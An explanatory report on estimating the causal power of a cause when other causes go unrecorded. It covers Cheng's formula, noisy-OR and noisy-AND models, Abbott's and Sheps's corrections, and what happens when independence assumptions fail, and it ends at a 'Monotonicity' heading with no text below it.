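# Estimating the strength of a cause when other causes of the effect are unobserved

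## The problem of causes that nobody recorded

The strength of a cause is how reliably it brings about its effect. Researchers usually have to estimate it from how often the effect occurs with the cause and without it. But most effects have several causes, and records rarely cover all of them. Some smokers with lung cancer would have developed it anyway, from asbestos, an inherited susceptibility, or a cause no one has thought of, and a count of smokers with lung cancer does not separate them from the people smoking made ill.

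The psychologist Patricia Cheng (1997), in *From Covariation to Causation*, showed how to estimate the strength of a known cause when other causes are unobserved, under certain assumptions. Tian and Pearl (2013) point out in *Probabilities of Causation* that her formula coincides with a measure that epidemiologists had already taken from Mindel Sheps's 1958 work. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, start from the same question about smoking and cancer, and ask what one can conclude when a hidden variable may influence both.

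Cheng illustrates the problem with an allergy test she once took. She suspected that certain foods gave her hives. Her doctor made a grid of scratches on her back, put a food sample on each one, and a few minutes later found hives at every spot. Cheng turned out to be allergic to scratches as well as to some food, and skin that the doctor scratched without applying food also broke out. Without knowing this, the doctor might have concluded that Cheng was allergic to everything on the grid. The test could not show which foods caused hives, because the scratches would have produced hives at every spot anyway. Hives were exactly as frequent with food as without it, but the doctor did not conclude that Cheng was allergic to none of the foods.

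Allergists now routinely guard against this. *The skin prick test* (Heinzerling, Mari and colleagues, 2013) advises against scratch tests for foods, partly because the results are harder to interpret. It recommends the prick test instead, with a negative control, which is one prick through the plain fluid that carries the extracts. Some people have dermographism, a condition in which the skin swells from mechanical irritation alone, and in them the control spot swells too. A positive control, a drop of histamine, should raise a swelling on any normally reactive skin. If the two controls swell equally, the doctor cannot interpret the test, according to the *Turkish Guideline for Diagnosis and Treatment of Allergic Rhinitis (ART)*. The negative control shows how much the skin reacts with no allergen, which is enough for a doctor judging the allergens, even though it does not explain why the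 skin reacts to a prick.

### Frequencies and strength

C is the observed candidate cause and E is the effect, and each is either present or absent. P1 is the frequency of E among cases with C, and P0, the base rate, is the frequency of E among cases without C.

P1 is a poor measure of C's strength because it includes cases where other causes produced the effect. Cheng gives the example of birth defects among the children of women who drank during pregnancy. The frequency of these defects is not the probability that alcohol produces a defect, since some of them have other causes. The two are equal only when no other cause is producing the effect. If C did nothing, P1 would be the rate at which the other causes produce the effect.

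The obvious remedy is to subtract the base rate, which gives the contrast, P1 − P0, written ΔP in psychology. Glymour and Cheng report in *Causal Mechanism and Probability* that the contrast was psychologists' most common standard for judging whether people reason correctly about causes. For every food tested on Cheng's back, the contrast is 1 − 1 = 0, the same as for a food that could never give her hives.

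The contrast can also mislead in less extreme cases. Glymour and Cheng imagine that a tobacco company finds a population in which smokers and nonsmokers match on every relevant variable, including genetic disposition. Everyone there is also exposed to a high level of asbestos, and lung cancer strikes 95% of the smokers and 90% of the nonsmokers. The contrast is 0.05, and a smoker might well decide that the pleasure is worth so small a risk. Glymour and Cheng put the strength of smoking in this population at 0.5, ten times the contrast. Both numbers can be right if smoking produces cancer in half of the people who smoke, regardless of their other exposures. Among 100 smokers, asbestos and the other causes would give cancer to 90 in any case. Smoking also produces cancer in about 45 of those 90, but this doesn't change the number of people with cancer. It produces cancer in five of the remaining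 ten, and these five extra cases account for the whole contrast. In a population with no other cause of lung cancer, smoking with the same strength would raise the rate from 0 to 0.5.

So the contrast depends on how often the other causes produce the effect, as well as on C's strength. Subtracting the base rate removes every case that the other causes would have produced, including those in which C would have produced the effect too. Cheng still finds the contrast useful as a cautious test of whether C is a cause at all, because a positive contrast is never larger than C's strength when the other causes are equally common with and without C. But it is a poor measure of that strength, and it gets worse as the base rate rises.

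### The noisy-OR model

Cheng calls the kind of strength that the contrast fails to capture causal power. The causal power of C, written p, is the probability that C, when present, produces the effect, whether or not another cause also does. No one can measure it directly by counting cases, because an observer can see that a smoker has cancer but not which cause produced it. Cheng compares causal power to the moving particles in the kinetic theory of gases, which explain why a gas's pressure and volume vary as they do, although nobody observed them.

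The background, B, is the event that some unobserved cause produces the effect on a given occasion. A cause that is present but does not produce the effect does not count. If someone breathes asbestos for years and it never gives them cancer, B is 0 for that person as far as asbestos is concerned. B also combines all the causes nobody recorded. Cheng treats all the alternatives to C, known and unknown, as one composite cause, and her method does not require listing them or estimating the strength of each. People who build belief networks, which are diagrams of variables joined by probabilities and are common in expert systems, do the same. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (2013) advises assessing a single base rate for "all other causes", on the ground that no model is ever complete.

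The link variable, q, is an unobserved variable that equals 1 if C would produce the effect on this occasion and 0 if it would not. Causal power is the probability that q is 1. The variable separates the presence of a cause from its success, so a lifelong smoker in whom smoking never produces cancer has C = 1 and q = 0. It has a value even when C is absent. Smoking would presumably have produced cancer in some people who never smoked, and for them q is 1.

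With these terms the whole model fits in one equation:

E = (q and C) or B

The effect occurs if C is present and works, or if the background works. When both work there is still only one effect, which is why the 45 smokers in the asbestos example added nothing to the count. Computer scientists call this a noisy-OR model. An ordinary OR gate switches on whenever any of its inputs is on, but in a noisy-OR model each input may fail, independently of the others. Cheng did not present her theory in these terms, but the philosopher Clark Glymour showed in *Psychological and Normative Theories of Causal Power and the Probabilities of Causes* (2013) that she had been using a noisy-OR model. He also showed that when the background is 0, the equation reduces to E = (q and C), so causal power, p, is the frequency with which E would occur if C were the only cause present.

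In this equation, the values of q, C and B determine the value of E, so all the uncertainty is in the unobserved variables. This may seem artificial to someone who thinks the biology of cancer is fundamentally random. Watson and Beckers study models in which the outcome remains a matter of chance even when every hidden variable is fixed. They prove that, without further restrictions, the two kinds of model allow exactly the same joint probabilities for whether C occurs and the values E would take with and without C. For the basic problem, then, placing the chance in q is a convenience that doesn't require a deterministic view of cancer.

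Because p is the probability of something unobserved, estimating it requires a guarantee that the observed frequencies determine its value. A quantity is identifiable, in Tian and Pearl's sense, if it can be expressed, under the stated assumptions, in probabilities of observed variables. If it is not identifiable, different values of it fit the same observations equally well. In the allergy test, B is 1 at every scratched spot, so E is 1 whatever q is. A food with a power of 0 and a food with a power of 1 both produce hives every time, and testing more spots would not help. Tian and Pearl name two general obstacles to identifying such quantities. The first is ignorance of how the causes combine to produce the effect, which the noisy-OR equation removes by assumption. The second is confounding, where a third factor influences both C and E, which the equation alone does not remove.

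### Seeing C and setting C

P1 is the frequency of the effect among cases where someone observed C. It may differ from the frequency that would result if someone brought C about.

In *Learning Causes*, Glymour uses yellow fingers to explain the difference between predicting an effect and changing it. Among people who grew up when cigarettes were unfiltered, yellowed fingers in youth and middle age went with lung cancer later in life, because smoking caused both. Making everyone wear gloves would have kept their fingers clean but left the cancer rate unchanged, unless the gloves also interfered with smoking. Glymour and Cheng imagine an actuary and the Surgeon General, the chief public health official of the United States, reading the same statistics. The actuary only wants to predict who will die, so the difference in cancer rates between people with and without yellow fingers is useful.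 That difference is irrelevant to the Surgeon General, who wants to know what would change the rate. The relevant differences are those among smokers alone and among nonsmokers alone, and both are zero.

The difference between observing a cause and setting it can be very large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a woman who has an unnoticed potassium deficiency on a fifth of her days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and has a migraine with probability 0.9, and on other days each probability is 0.1. Bananas have no effect on her migraines. Yet she has a migraine on about 65% of the days when she eats one and on about 12% of the days when she does not, a contrast of 0.53. If she decided whether to eat a banana by tossing a coin, the rate would be 26% either way, because eating one would no longer be a sign of the deficiency.

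Randomized trials work on the same principle. A coin flip or its equivalent decides who gets the drug, rather than the patient's education, insurance or health. The effect is then equally likely whether C is observed or set by intervention. The general condition is no confounding, meaning that C occurs independently of the background and the link variable.

Nobody could run such a trial on smoking, and for a time it seemed possible that smoking, like yellow fingers, was associated with lung cancer without causing it. The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed in 1958 that an unmeasured genetic factor might cause people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (2026) reviews what happened to this idea. Smokers were dying of lung cancer at about nine times the rate of nonsmokers, and Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that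 a gene could account for this only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers, which they thought implausible. Much later, researchers did find variants on chromosome 15 that affect both smoking and lung cancer, so Fisher was right that such a factor exists. But its effect is much too weak to explain the ninefold difference. Among people who smoke the same amount, two copies of the variant multiply the odds of lung cancer by about 1.7.

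### The example: 60 and 20

From here on, the report uses an invented example. The effect occurs in 60 of 100 cases with C and in 20 of 100 cases without C. Nobody recorded what produced the effect in those 20. Suppose there is no confounding, so that background causes produce the effect about as often in both groups. The noisy-OR equation then allows the following conclusions about each kind of case.

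| Recorded | Cases | What follows about q and B |
|---|---|---|
| C present, E present | 60 | at least one of them is 1 |
| C present, E absent | 40 | both are 0 |
| C absent, E present | 20 | B is 1, and q may be 0 or 1 |
| C absent, E absent | 80 | B is 0, and q may be 0 or 1 |

P1 is 0.6, P0 is 0.2 and the contrast is 0.4. Of the 60 cases in the top row, C alone produced the effect in some, the background alone produced it in others, and both did in the rest, but the record does not show which are which. Since the effect occurred in 20 cases without C, about 20 of the 60 would have shown it anyway, which leaves about 40 in which C alone produced it.

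We don't know how often C also worked among the 20 cases that would have shown the effect anyway. If it never did, C succeeded in 40 cases out of 100 and its causal power is 0.4, the same as the contrast. If it always did, C succeeded in 60 and its power is 0.6, the same as P1. From the table alone, one can conclude only that C's power is between 0.4 and 0.6, because the effect would look the same in those 20 cases whether or not C also worked.

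## Calculating causal power from two frequencies

The range from 0.4 to 0.6 narrows to a single number if we also assume that C works independently of the background causes. C then succeeds at the same rate in the 20 cases that would have shown the effect anyway as in the other 80. In those 80 cases, the effect occurred only where C produced it, which was in 40 cases. The causal power of C is therefore 40/80, or 0.5. C presumably also worked in about 10 of the other 20 cases, where its success could not be observed, for a total of about 50 successes in 100 cases.

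### The derivation

Cheng's formula puts this reasoning into algebra, starting from the noisy-OR equation, E = (q and C) or B. The probability that B is 1 is w, and the probability that q is 1 is p, as before. Without confounding, C occurs independently of B and q, so w and p are the same whether C is present or absent.

When C is absent, the equation reduces to E = B. The effect occurs exactly when the background produces it, so

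P0 = w

When C is present, the equation becomes E = q or B. The probability that at least one of two events happens is the sum of their probabilities minus the probability that both happen, because the sum counts the double cases twice. If q and B are independent, the probability that both happen is w times p, so

P1 = w + p − wp

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the contrast:

P1 − P0 = p − wp = p(1 − w)

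Replacing w with P0 and dividing both sides by 1 − P0 gives causal power:

p = (P1 − P0) / (1 − P0)

With P1 = 0.6 and P0 = 0.2, this is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

The contrast is usually smaller than causal power because it equals p multiplied by 1 − w, the share of cases that the background leaves without the effect. C can make a visible difference only in those cases, so dividing the contrast by their share gives p. Glymour and Cheng use the same numbers to calculate in the other direction, from causal power to frequency. If smoking has a power of 0.5, and other causes give lung cancer to 20% of a population, then smoking produces cancer in half of the remaining 80%. That adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the rate, which rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

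A second route to the formula is to count the cases that escape the effect. Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, take this route for treatments that raise a patient's risk. A case with C escapes only if C fails and the background fails too, so 1 − P1 = (1 − p)(1 − w). A case without C escapes if the background fails, so 1 − P0 = 1 − w. Dividing one by the other leaves

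(1 − P1) / (1 − P0) = 1 − p

The left side is the survival ratio, a name epidemiologists use even when the effect is not death. In the example, 40 of 100 cases escape the effect with C and 80 of 100 escape it without C, so the survival ratio is 40/80 = 0.5. C therefore produces the effect in half of the cases that would otherwise escape it, and its power is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

### Why the other causes can remain unknown

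The derivation uses a single number, w, for all the unobserved causes. Cheng originally multiplied the probability that the alternative causes are present by the probability that they produce the effect when present. Her first version of the formula therefore divided the contrast by 1 minus this product.

She raised an obvious objection to the formula herself. The strength of the alternative causes is also a causal power, so if the formula requires knowing it, nobody can estimate one power without already knowing another. She answers that the formula needs only the product of that strength and the probability that the alternative causes are present. This product is the probability that the background produces the effect, which is P0.

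A base rate of 0.2 might come from a weak cause that is always present and works one time in five, a cause that is present in one case in five and always works, or a cause that is present half the time and works in 40% of those cases. It might also come from a dozen unidentified causes. All of these give w = 0.2, and with P1 = 0.6 they all give C a power of 0.5. We cannot tell from the frequencies which explanation is true, but we do not need to know this to estimate C's power.

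Cheng's 1997 theory improved on her earlier work by allowing a person to begin with no knowledge of any particular cause. In 1995 she and Keith Holyoak had proposed that people judge a cause by comparing cases in which the other plausible causes are held fixed. People must already know the other causes to do this, so Cheng and Holyoak also had to explain how people learn about those causes. They supposed that people first pick out likely causes by simple association, but Cheng later conceded that this undermined the justification for calling the result causal.

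The formula still assumes that the unknown causes work as often with C as without it. Assigning exposure to C by coin toss can ensure this without anyone listing the causes. But it doesn't make q and B independent of each other, which has to be assumed separately.

### The asbestos example

In Glymour and Cheng's asbestos population, where 95% of smokers and 90% of nonsmokers develop lung cancer, the causal power of smoking is

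p = (0.95 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5

The size of the effect is easier to see by counting the people who avoid lung cancer, who are ten of every 100 nonsmokers but only five of every 100 smokers. Smoking halves the chance of avoiding the disease, just as C halves the chance of avoiding the effect in the 60 and 20 example, although the contrast there is eight times as large.

Glymour and Cheng note that nobody could measure this power by experiment, because that would mean assigning people with no other cause of the disease to smoke. It has to be calculated instead, and in this population that means dividing the contrast by 0.1, which multiplies any error in the contrast by ten. One more cancer per 100 smokers would raise the estimate from 0.5 to 0.6.

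### Causes that prevent the effect

Some causes make an effect less frequent, and the same treatment can prevent one effect and produce another. Huitfeldt and colleagues give the example of penicillin for a streptococcal throat infection, which can prevent rheumatic fever but can also cause anaphylaxis, a dangerous allergic reaction.

Cheng defines preventive power as the probability that C, when present, stops an effect that would otherwise occur. The link variable q now equals 1 if C would stop the effect on this occasion, and the equation becomes

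E = B and not (q and C)

The effect occurs if the background produces it and C does not stop it. Computer scientists call this a noisy-AND model. The derivation is shorter than the first one. When C is absent, the effect again occurs whenever the background produces it, so P0 = w. When C is present, the background must produce the effect and C must fail to stop it. If q and B are independent,

P1 = w(1 − p)

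Subtracting this from P0 gives P0 − P1 = wp. Replacing w with P0 and dividing by it gives preventive power:

p = (P0 − P1) / P0

Suppose that 60 of 100 people who don't take a drug get a headache, and 20 of 100 people who take it do. About 60 of the people who took the drug would have had a headache without it, so the drug prevented about 40 headaches. Its preventive power is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. The other 40 people who took it would not have had a headache anyway, so they give no information about the drug. The independence assumption implies that it would have prevented headaches in two thirds of them too, if they had been going to get one.

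These are the frequencies from the main example with P1 and P0 exchanged, but the power is 0.67 instead of 0.5. Both causes change the frequency by 40 cases per 100. A cause that raises it from 20 to 60 could visibly produce the effect in 80 cases, so its power is 40/80. A cause that lowers it from 60 to 20 could visibly prevent the effect in only 60 cases, so its power is 40/60.

The base rate therefore affects the two kinds of power in opposite ways. The table shows the power that corresponds to a change of 0.3 in the effect's frequency at different base rates.

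| Base rate, P0 | Causal power if C raises the frequency by 0.3 | Preventive power if C lowers it by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | impossible |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 1 | impossible | 0.30 |

The contrast equals the power of a producing cause only when the effect never occurs without the cause. It equals the power of a preventive cause, apart from the minus sign, only when the effect always occurs without the cause.

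Which formula applies depends on whether C raises or lowers the frequency of the effect. In a noisy-OR model without confounding, P1 cannot be lower than P0, because adding a cause that can only produce the effect never makes the effect rarer. If P1 is clearly lower, the model is wrong for that cause, and the first formula gives a negative number, which cannot be a probability. Statisticians have combined the two formulas in one measure, which Huitfeldt and colleagues trace to separate proposals by van der Laan and colleagues in 2007 and by Baker and Jackson in 2018. The measure ranges from −1 to 1. It equals the causal power when C raises the frequency, the negative of the preventive power when C lowers it, and 0 when the frequency does not change. It is 0.5 for the main example and −0.67 for the headache drug.

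### When the formulas give no answer

If the effect always occurs without C, then P0 = 1, and the formula for causal power divides by zero. In Cheng's allergy test, hives appeared at every scratched spot with or without food, so the formula gives (1 − 1)/(1 − 1), or 0/0. With w = 1, the equation for the contrast, P1 − P0 = p(1 − w), becomes 0 = p × 0, which is true for every value of p, so causal power is undefined rather than zero. If hives had appeared at 90% of the spots both with and without food, the formula would give 0/0.1 = 0, and the doctor could conclude that the foods did not produce hives.

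Preventive power, by contrast, is undefined when P0 = 0, because a cause cannot prevent an effect that was never going to occur. Cheng illustrates this with an imaginary trial of a new headache drug. An assistant randomly assigns people to receive the drug or a placebo, finds no difference in headaches between the groups, and reports that the drug does not work. The researcher then discovers that nobody in either group had a headache, before or after treatment. Random assignment prevented confounding, but the formula gives (0 − 0)/0, so the trial cannot show whether the drug relieves headaches.

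A frequency that makes one formula unusable is ideal for the other. The headache trial provides good evidence that the drug does not *cause* headaches, since its causal power is (0 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 0. Similarly, the allergy test could have detected a food that prevents hives, because every spot would have broken out without the food and even one clear spot would have been a sign of prevention. All the spots broke out, so the preventive power of each food is (1 − 1)/1 = 0.

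Cheng concludes from this that it is best to test whether something produces an effect where other causes are absent, and whether it prevents an effect where the effect would otherwise be certain. In her example, a toddler drops a ceramic plate on the floor and it breaks. The plate was not breaking before the child dropped it, and little else changed at that moment. With P0 = 0 and P1 = 1, the contrast and the causal power of dropping the plate are both 1.

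### Where the formula came from

Cheng was not the first person to use this formula. Entomologists had needed it in the 1920s, because some insects in any test of a poison die for other reasons. Abbott (1925), in *A method of computing the effectiveness of an insecticide*, proposed the correction that entomologists still call Abbott's formula. W. S. Abbott worked at the US Department of Agriculture, and the paper was very short. Even so, Finney (1952), in *Probit Analysis*, a textbook on the statistics of such tests, points out that Tattersfield and Morris had used the same correction a year earlier. Finney derives it in one line. If a proportion C of the insects would die without any poison, and the poison kills a proportion P of those that would otherwise survive, the total death rate is C + P(1 − C), provided the two kinds of death are independent. Solving for P gives the formula. (Finney's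 C is the base rate, P0.)

Finney works through a test of derris, an insecticide made from a plant root, on grain beetles. Of 129 beetles that received the spray fluid without any derris, 21 were affected, about 16%. At the lowest dose of one root, 58 of 126 beetles were affected, or 46%. Taking 17% as the natural rate, Finney calculates that the poison alone would kill a share of (0.46 − 0.17)/(1 − 0.17) = 0.349. The same correction works for insect eggs that fail to hatch because they were never fertilized, and for fungus spores that would not have germinated even without a fungicide.

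Researchers still use Abbott's formula in insecticide tests. *Vector competence for dengue-2 virus of permethrin resistant/ susceptible Aedes aegypti sub-populations*, a study of mosquitoes in Kenya, sets out the World Health Organization's 2022 rules. If fewer than 5% of the untreated mosquitoes die, the test is valid without correction. If 5% to 20% die, researchers must correct the result with Abbott's formula, and if more than 20% die, they must discard the test and repeat it. The correction can change whether a mosquito population is classed as resistant, which happens when the insecticide kills fewer than 90%. If 91% of the treated mosquitoes and 15% of the untreated ones die, the corrected figure is (0.91 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.15), or about 89%, so the population counts as resistant.

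Some researchers write the formula in terms of survivors. *Eco-Friendly Management of Acanthoscelides obtectus Through Individual and Combined Applications of 1,8-Cineole*, which tests treatments against a beetle that attacks stored beans, subtracts the percentage of insects alive in the treated group from the percentage alive in the control group, then divides by the control percentage. This gives the same result, because it equals 1 minus the survival ratio.

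Abbott had no reason to consider causes that prevent death, but the entomologist C. I. Bliss extended the approach to them in 1939, according to *Mindel C. Sheps* (Huitfeldt, 2023). In 1958, the Canadian physician and biostatistician Mindel Sheps published a version for medicine in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in a paper on whether to count the living or the dead. If an exposure raises deaths from 20 in 100 to 60 in 100, the number of dead rises by 200% and the number of living falls by 50%. For harmful exposures, Sheps recommended the percentage decrease in the living, because these exposures act on people who would otherwise have survived. For beneficial treatments, which act on people who would otherwise have died, she recommended the percentage decrease in the dead. Cheng later derived the same two formulas. Huitfeldt and colleagues have since shown that, under certain biological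 assumptions, the measures Sheps preferred stay the same from one group of patients to another.

Epidemiologists call Sheps's measure for harmful exposures the relative difference and, as Tian and Pearl note, use it to measure how susceptible a population is to a risk factor. It has a slightly narrower meaning than causal power. In the main example, the relative difference is one half because C produces the effect in half of the 80 cases that would not otherwise have had it. Causal power covers all 100 cases, including the 20 that would have had the effect anyway. The two are equal only because the noisy-OR model assumes that C works equally often in both groups.

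Cheng derived the formula in 1997 while studying how people infer causes from what they observe. She called her theory power PC, short for a causal power theory of the probabilistic contrast model. A year later, Glymour recognized the noisy-OR and noisy-AND gates in her equations. Computer scientists already used these gates in expert systems, partly because the diagrams made it easier to collect experts' judgments. Glymour thought the connection with Cheng's findings about ordinary judgment might not be an accident. Because of the connection, researchers could also use methods for networks of gates to answer questions about more complicated arrangements of causes.

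Huitfeldt lists several more researchers who independently found versions of Sheps's idea, and takes the variety of their fields as a sign that the idea is a natural one to arrive at. That is fair, but it is weak evidence that the formula correctly describes any particular cause. Finney had already called Abbott's correction an application of the well-known rule for combining independent probabilities, and anyone who assumes that two causes work independently will get the same formula, even if that assumption is wrong.

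## What each independence assumption does

The estimate of 0.5 in the main example rests on four assumptions. The first is no confounding, which means that C occurs independently of the background and the link variable. The second is that the link variable is independent of the background. The third is that no unobserved cause prevents the effect. The fourth, called monotonicity, is that C never prevents the effect in any individual case. Assigning C at random guarantees only the first, so it is useful to know what the formula gives when one of the others fails.

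Cheng separates two kinds of independence in a footnote. Two causes occur independently if one is equally common with and without the other. They influence the effect independently if one is equally likely to work whether or not the other works. *How multiple causes combine* illustrates the difference with an effect that occurs when X and Y are present together but not when Y is present alone, which suggests that X is the cause. If nobody has seen Y alone, either cause could be responsible. If the effect is also absent when X is present alone, the causes seem to work only in combination, which means they do not influence the effect independently. When Y is an unrecorded background cause, no one can pick out the cases of X without Y needed to discover this.

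### When the link depends on the background

Some people might inherit lungs that are vulnerable to both asbestos and tobacco smoke. Smoking would then produce cancer more often in people who also get cancer from asbestos, so q and B would not be independent. Assigning people to smoke at random would not change this, because the vulnerability exists before they start smoking.

The start of the derivation still holds. Without confounding, P0 is the probability that B is 1. When C is present, the effect occurs if B is 1, or if B is 0 and q is 1. These two possibilities never overlap, so their probabilities add up:

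P1 = P(B = 1) + P(q = 1 and B = 0)

Subtracting P0 leaves the contrast:

P1 − P0 = P(q = 1 and B = 0)

The probability that B is 0 is 1 − P0. Dividing by it gives

(P1 − P0) / (1 − P0) = P(q = 1, given that B = 0)

This equation holds whether or not q and B are independent. Its left side is Cheng's formula, so among the cases where the background does not produce the effect, the formula always gives the proportion in which the cause does.

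Causal power, p, also counts the successes where B is 1, which can have any probability from 0 to P0. Adding them to the contrast gives

P1 − P0 ≤ p ≤ P1

In the main example this is the range from 0.4 to 0.6. The width of the range always equals the base rate, so the range is wide when the base rate is high. In Glymour and Cheng's asbestos population, where 95% of smokers and 90% of nonsmokers get lung cancer, the power of smoking could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.95. Only the independence assumption singles out their figure of 0.5, which is in the middle of that range. If people vulnerable to asbestos are also more vulnerable to smoke, the true figure is above 0.5.

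For some purposes this doesn't matter. Tian and Pearl define the probability of sufficiency as the probability that a case with neither C nor E would have shown E if C had been present. Their example is a policy maker who wants to know how dangerous an exposure would be to healthy people who have not had it. In the noisy-OR model, a case with neither C nor E has B = 0, so C would have produced the effect exactly when q is 1. The formula therefore gives the probability of sufficiency even without independence. A healthy nonsmoker in the asbestos population can take 0.5 as the chance that smoking would have given them cancer. But someone who wants to know what smoking would do if the asbestos were gone also needs to know how it would affect the 90% whose cancer the asbestos now causes, and the data give no information about that.

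The same distinction applies to Finney's beetles. A weak beetle may be both more likely to die naturally and easier to poison. Abbott's correction still gives the right figure, about 35%, for the beetles that would otherwise have survived. Among all the beetles, derris alone might kill as few as 29% or as many as 46%.

For preventive causes, the formula gives the share of successes among cases where B is 1. Without independence, the headache drug's power over all 100 people could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. This rarely matters in practice, because few people need to know how well a headache drug works on people who would not have had a headache.

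### Causes with strengths and people with dispositions

In Cheng's model, strength is a property of the cause, so smoking has the same probability of producing cancer in anyone who smokes. Glymour compares this with a framework from statistics, which he credits to Donald Rubin and Paul Holland, that treats strength as a property of people. People differ in how they would respond to a cause, and a study can only estimate how common each kind of response is. Glymour calls the difference between the two views "metaphysics, but not just metaphysics", because it affects what one can estimate.

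His simple version of the framework has four kinds of case. U stands for the other causes and is assumed to be always present, like the asbestos. The table shows three populations that fit the main example.

| Kind | What makes it show the effect | Population 1 | Population 2 | Population 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | only C | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| u | only U | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| cu | either C or U | 0 | 10 | 20 |
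| n | neither | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Power of C | | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

In each population the effect occurs in 60 of 100 cases with C and in 20 of 100 without it. The power of C is the share of cases of kinds c and cu, the cases that respond to C. The populations differ only in how they divide the 20 cases that respond to U between kinds u and cu. No experiment on C can reveal this division, because those 20 cases show the effect whether or not C is present.

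Glymour works out when the framework agrees with Cheng's model. Responding to C and responding to U are independent only if the share of cases that respond to both equals the product of the two separate shares:

P(cu) = [P(c) + P(cu)] × [P(u) + P(cu)]

Multiplying this out and rearranging gives his condition:

P(u) × P(c) / P(cu) = 1 − P(u) − P(c) − P(cu)

The right side is the share of kind n, so the condition amounts to P(c) × P(u) = P(cu) × P(n). Only Population 2 satisfies it, since 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.4. If people simply come in kinds, there is no reason for the kinds to occur in proportions that meet this condition, and when they don't, causal power cannot be estimated with U unobserved. Glymour adds that causal power makes little sense in Rubin's framework, because the framework assigns no strength to the cause itself.

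Danks (2018), in *Privileged (Default) Causal Cognition*, argues that people should assume by default that each cause has its own strength, regardless of what the other causes are doing, unless other knowledge overrides that assumption. Without some assumption like this, they would need a separate probability for every combination of causes, which for ten causes means 1,024 probabilities instead of ten strengths. This is a good reason to start with independence when nothing is known about the causes, but it is not evidence that any two causes, such as smoking and asbestos, really are independent.

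Glymour also considers a fifth kind of case, which shows the effect only when C and U are both present. If U is always present, these cases look like kind c, because they show the effect whenever C is present. Suppose 15 of the 40 cases in the top row are of this fifth kind. The formula still gives 0.5, and C would still produce the effect in half of the cases that lack it, as long as U remains. If U disappeared, those 15 cases would no longer respond to C. Cheng calls a strength that depends on the surrounding conditions a contextual power.

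### Unobserved preventers

So far, all the background causes have produced the effect. Some unobserved causes may prevent it instead. Imagine that some people's immune systems destroy early tumours, whatever started them. Let F equal 1 when such a preventer works, and let v be the probability of this. Suppose that F is independent of C, B and q, and that q and B are independent again. The equation becomes

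E = [(q and C) or B] and not F

With w as the probability that B is 1, the two frequencies are

P0 = w(1 − v)

P1 = (w + p − wp)(1 − v)

Subtracting one from the other gives

P1 − P0 = p(1 − w)(1 − v)

Since w(1 − v) is P0, the product (1 − w)(1 − v) equals 1 − v − P0. Solving for p gives

p = (P1 − P0) / (1 − v − P0)

This is Cheng's formula with v subtracted from the denominator. If v is 0, the two formulas are the same. If v is positive, the denominator is smaller and p is larger, so Cheng's formula gives a lower bound on p. The effect occurs in P1 of the cases with C, so the preventer can work in at most 1 − P1 of them. If it works in exactly that many, the denominator is P1 − P0 and p is 1. In the main example, therefore, p can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.

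| Share of cases in which the preventer works, v | Causal power of C in the main example |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 |

In the last row, C works every time, and the preventer accounts for all 40 cases that had C but not the effect. In the asbestos population, smoking could have a power of 1 instead of 0.5 if a preventer protected only one person in 20.

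The formula fails because its denominator, 1 − P0, is meant to be the share of cases in which C could produce the effect, but when a preventer is active, some of these cases would stay free of the effect even if C were acting. Glymour concludes that the power of C cannot be estimated from observed frequencies or from experiments on C. Cheng and Novick, in *Constraints and Nonconstraints in Causal Learning*, nevertheless defend the simple estimate as useful for predicting what an intervention would do, because it errs on the low side.

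The estimate of 0.5 is exact for predicting how often introducing C would produce the effect in cases that lack it, as long as the preventer stays as common as it is. This probability, called the probability of sufficiency, is still 0.5 in every row of the table. If v is 0.2, for instance, C has a power of 0.67, but it would produce the effect in only 40 of the 80 cases that lack it, because the preventer would sometimes block C.

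#### Why preventive power survives

An unobserved preventer does not interfere with estimating the power of another preventer. If C can stop the effect and works independently of B and F,

P0 = w(1 − v)

P1 = w(1 − v)(1 − p)

Dividing the second line by the first cancels w and v, so P1/P0 = 1 − p, and preventive power is (P0 − P1)/P0 as before. Suppose 80 of 100 people would get a headache, but a good night's sleep prevents a quarter of these headaches and leaves 60. The drug reduces the 60 to 20, so its power is 0.67, whether or not anyone knows about the sleep. Glymour notes that the derivation also works for several independent preventers.

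The two cases differ because the records do not show why an effect is absent. Either nothing produced it, or something produced it and something else stopped it. An effect that is present has only one explanation at this level of detail, that something produced it and nothing stopped it. A preventer's influence is visible among the cases that would otherwise have the effect, which are exactly the cases P0 measures.

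#### A preventer that blocks only one cause

Some preventers interfere with one cause and leave the others alone. Glymour shows that the power of C can still be estimated if the preventer blocks only another cause, D. He writes the model as

E = (q and C) or [r and D and not F]

where r is the link variable for D. Everything in the square brackets is independent of C, so the whole expression can take the place of B, and the derivation continues unchanged.

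Danks's running example is heart rate, with caffeine and exercise as separate causes. Suppose that exercise would raise the heart rate of 40% of a group above normal, but a drug that some of them take blocks this in half of those cases. The drug does not change the effect of caffeine. For someone estimating the power of caffeine, the background has a probability of 0.2, and the formula gives the correct answer. But someone estimating the power of exercise without knowing about the drug would get 0.2 instead of 0.4. If the drug blocked caffeine instead, the estimate for caffeine would be too low. Danks points out that one can treat a preventer and the cause it blocks as a single, weaker cause. The figure of 0.2 is then correct for exercise in a group where this many people take the drug.

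One therefore has to know which causes a preventer blocks, not only that it prevents the effect. Danks also distinguishes a drug that stops other causes from raising the heart rate, such as a beta blocker, from one that slows the heart directly, as most anaesthetics do. If heart rate is recorded only as high or low, the two drugs look the same. Recording it as low, normal or high would distinguish them, because only the anaesthetic pushes the rate below normal.

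### Monotonicity

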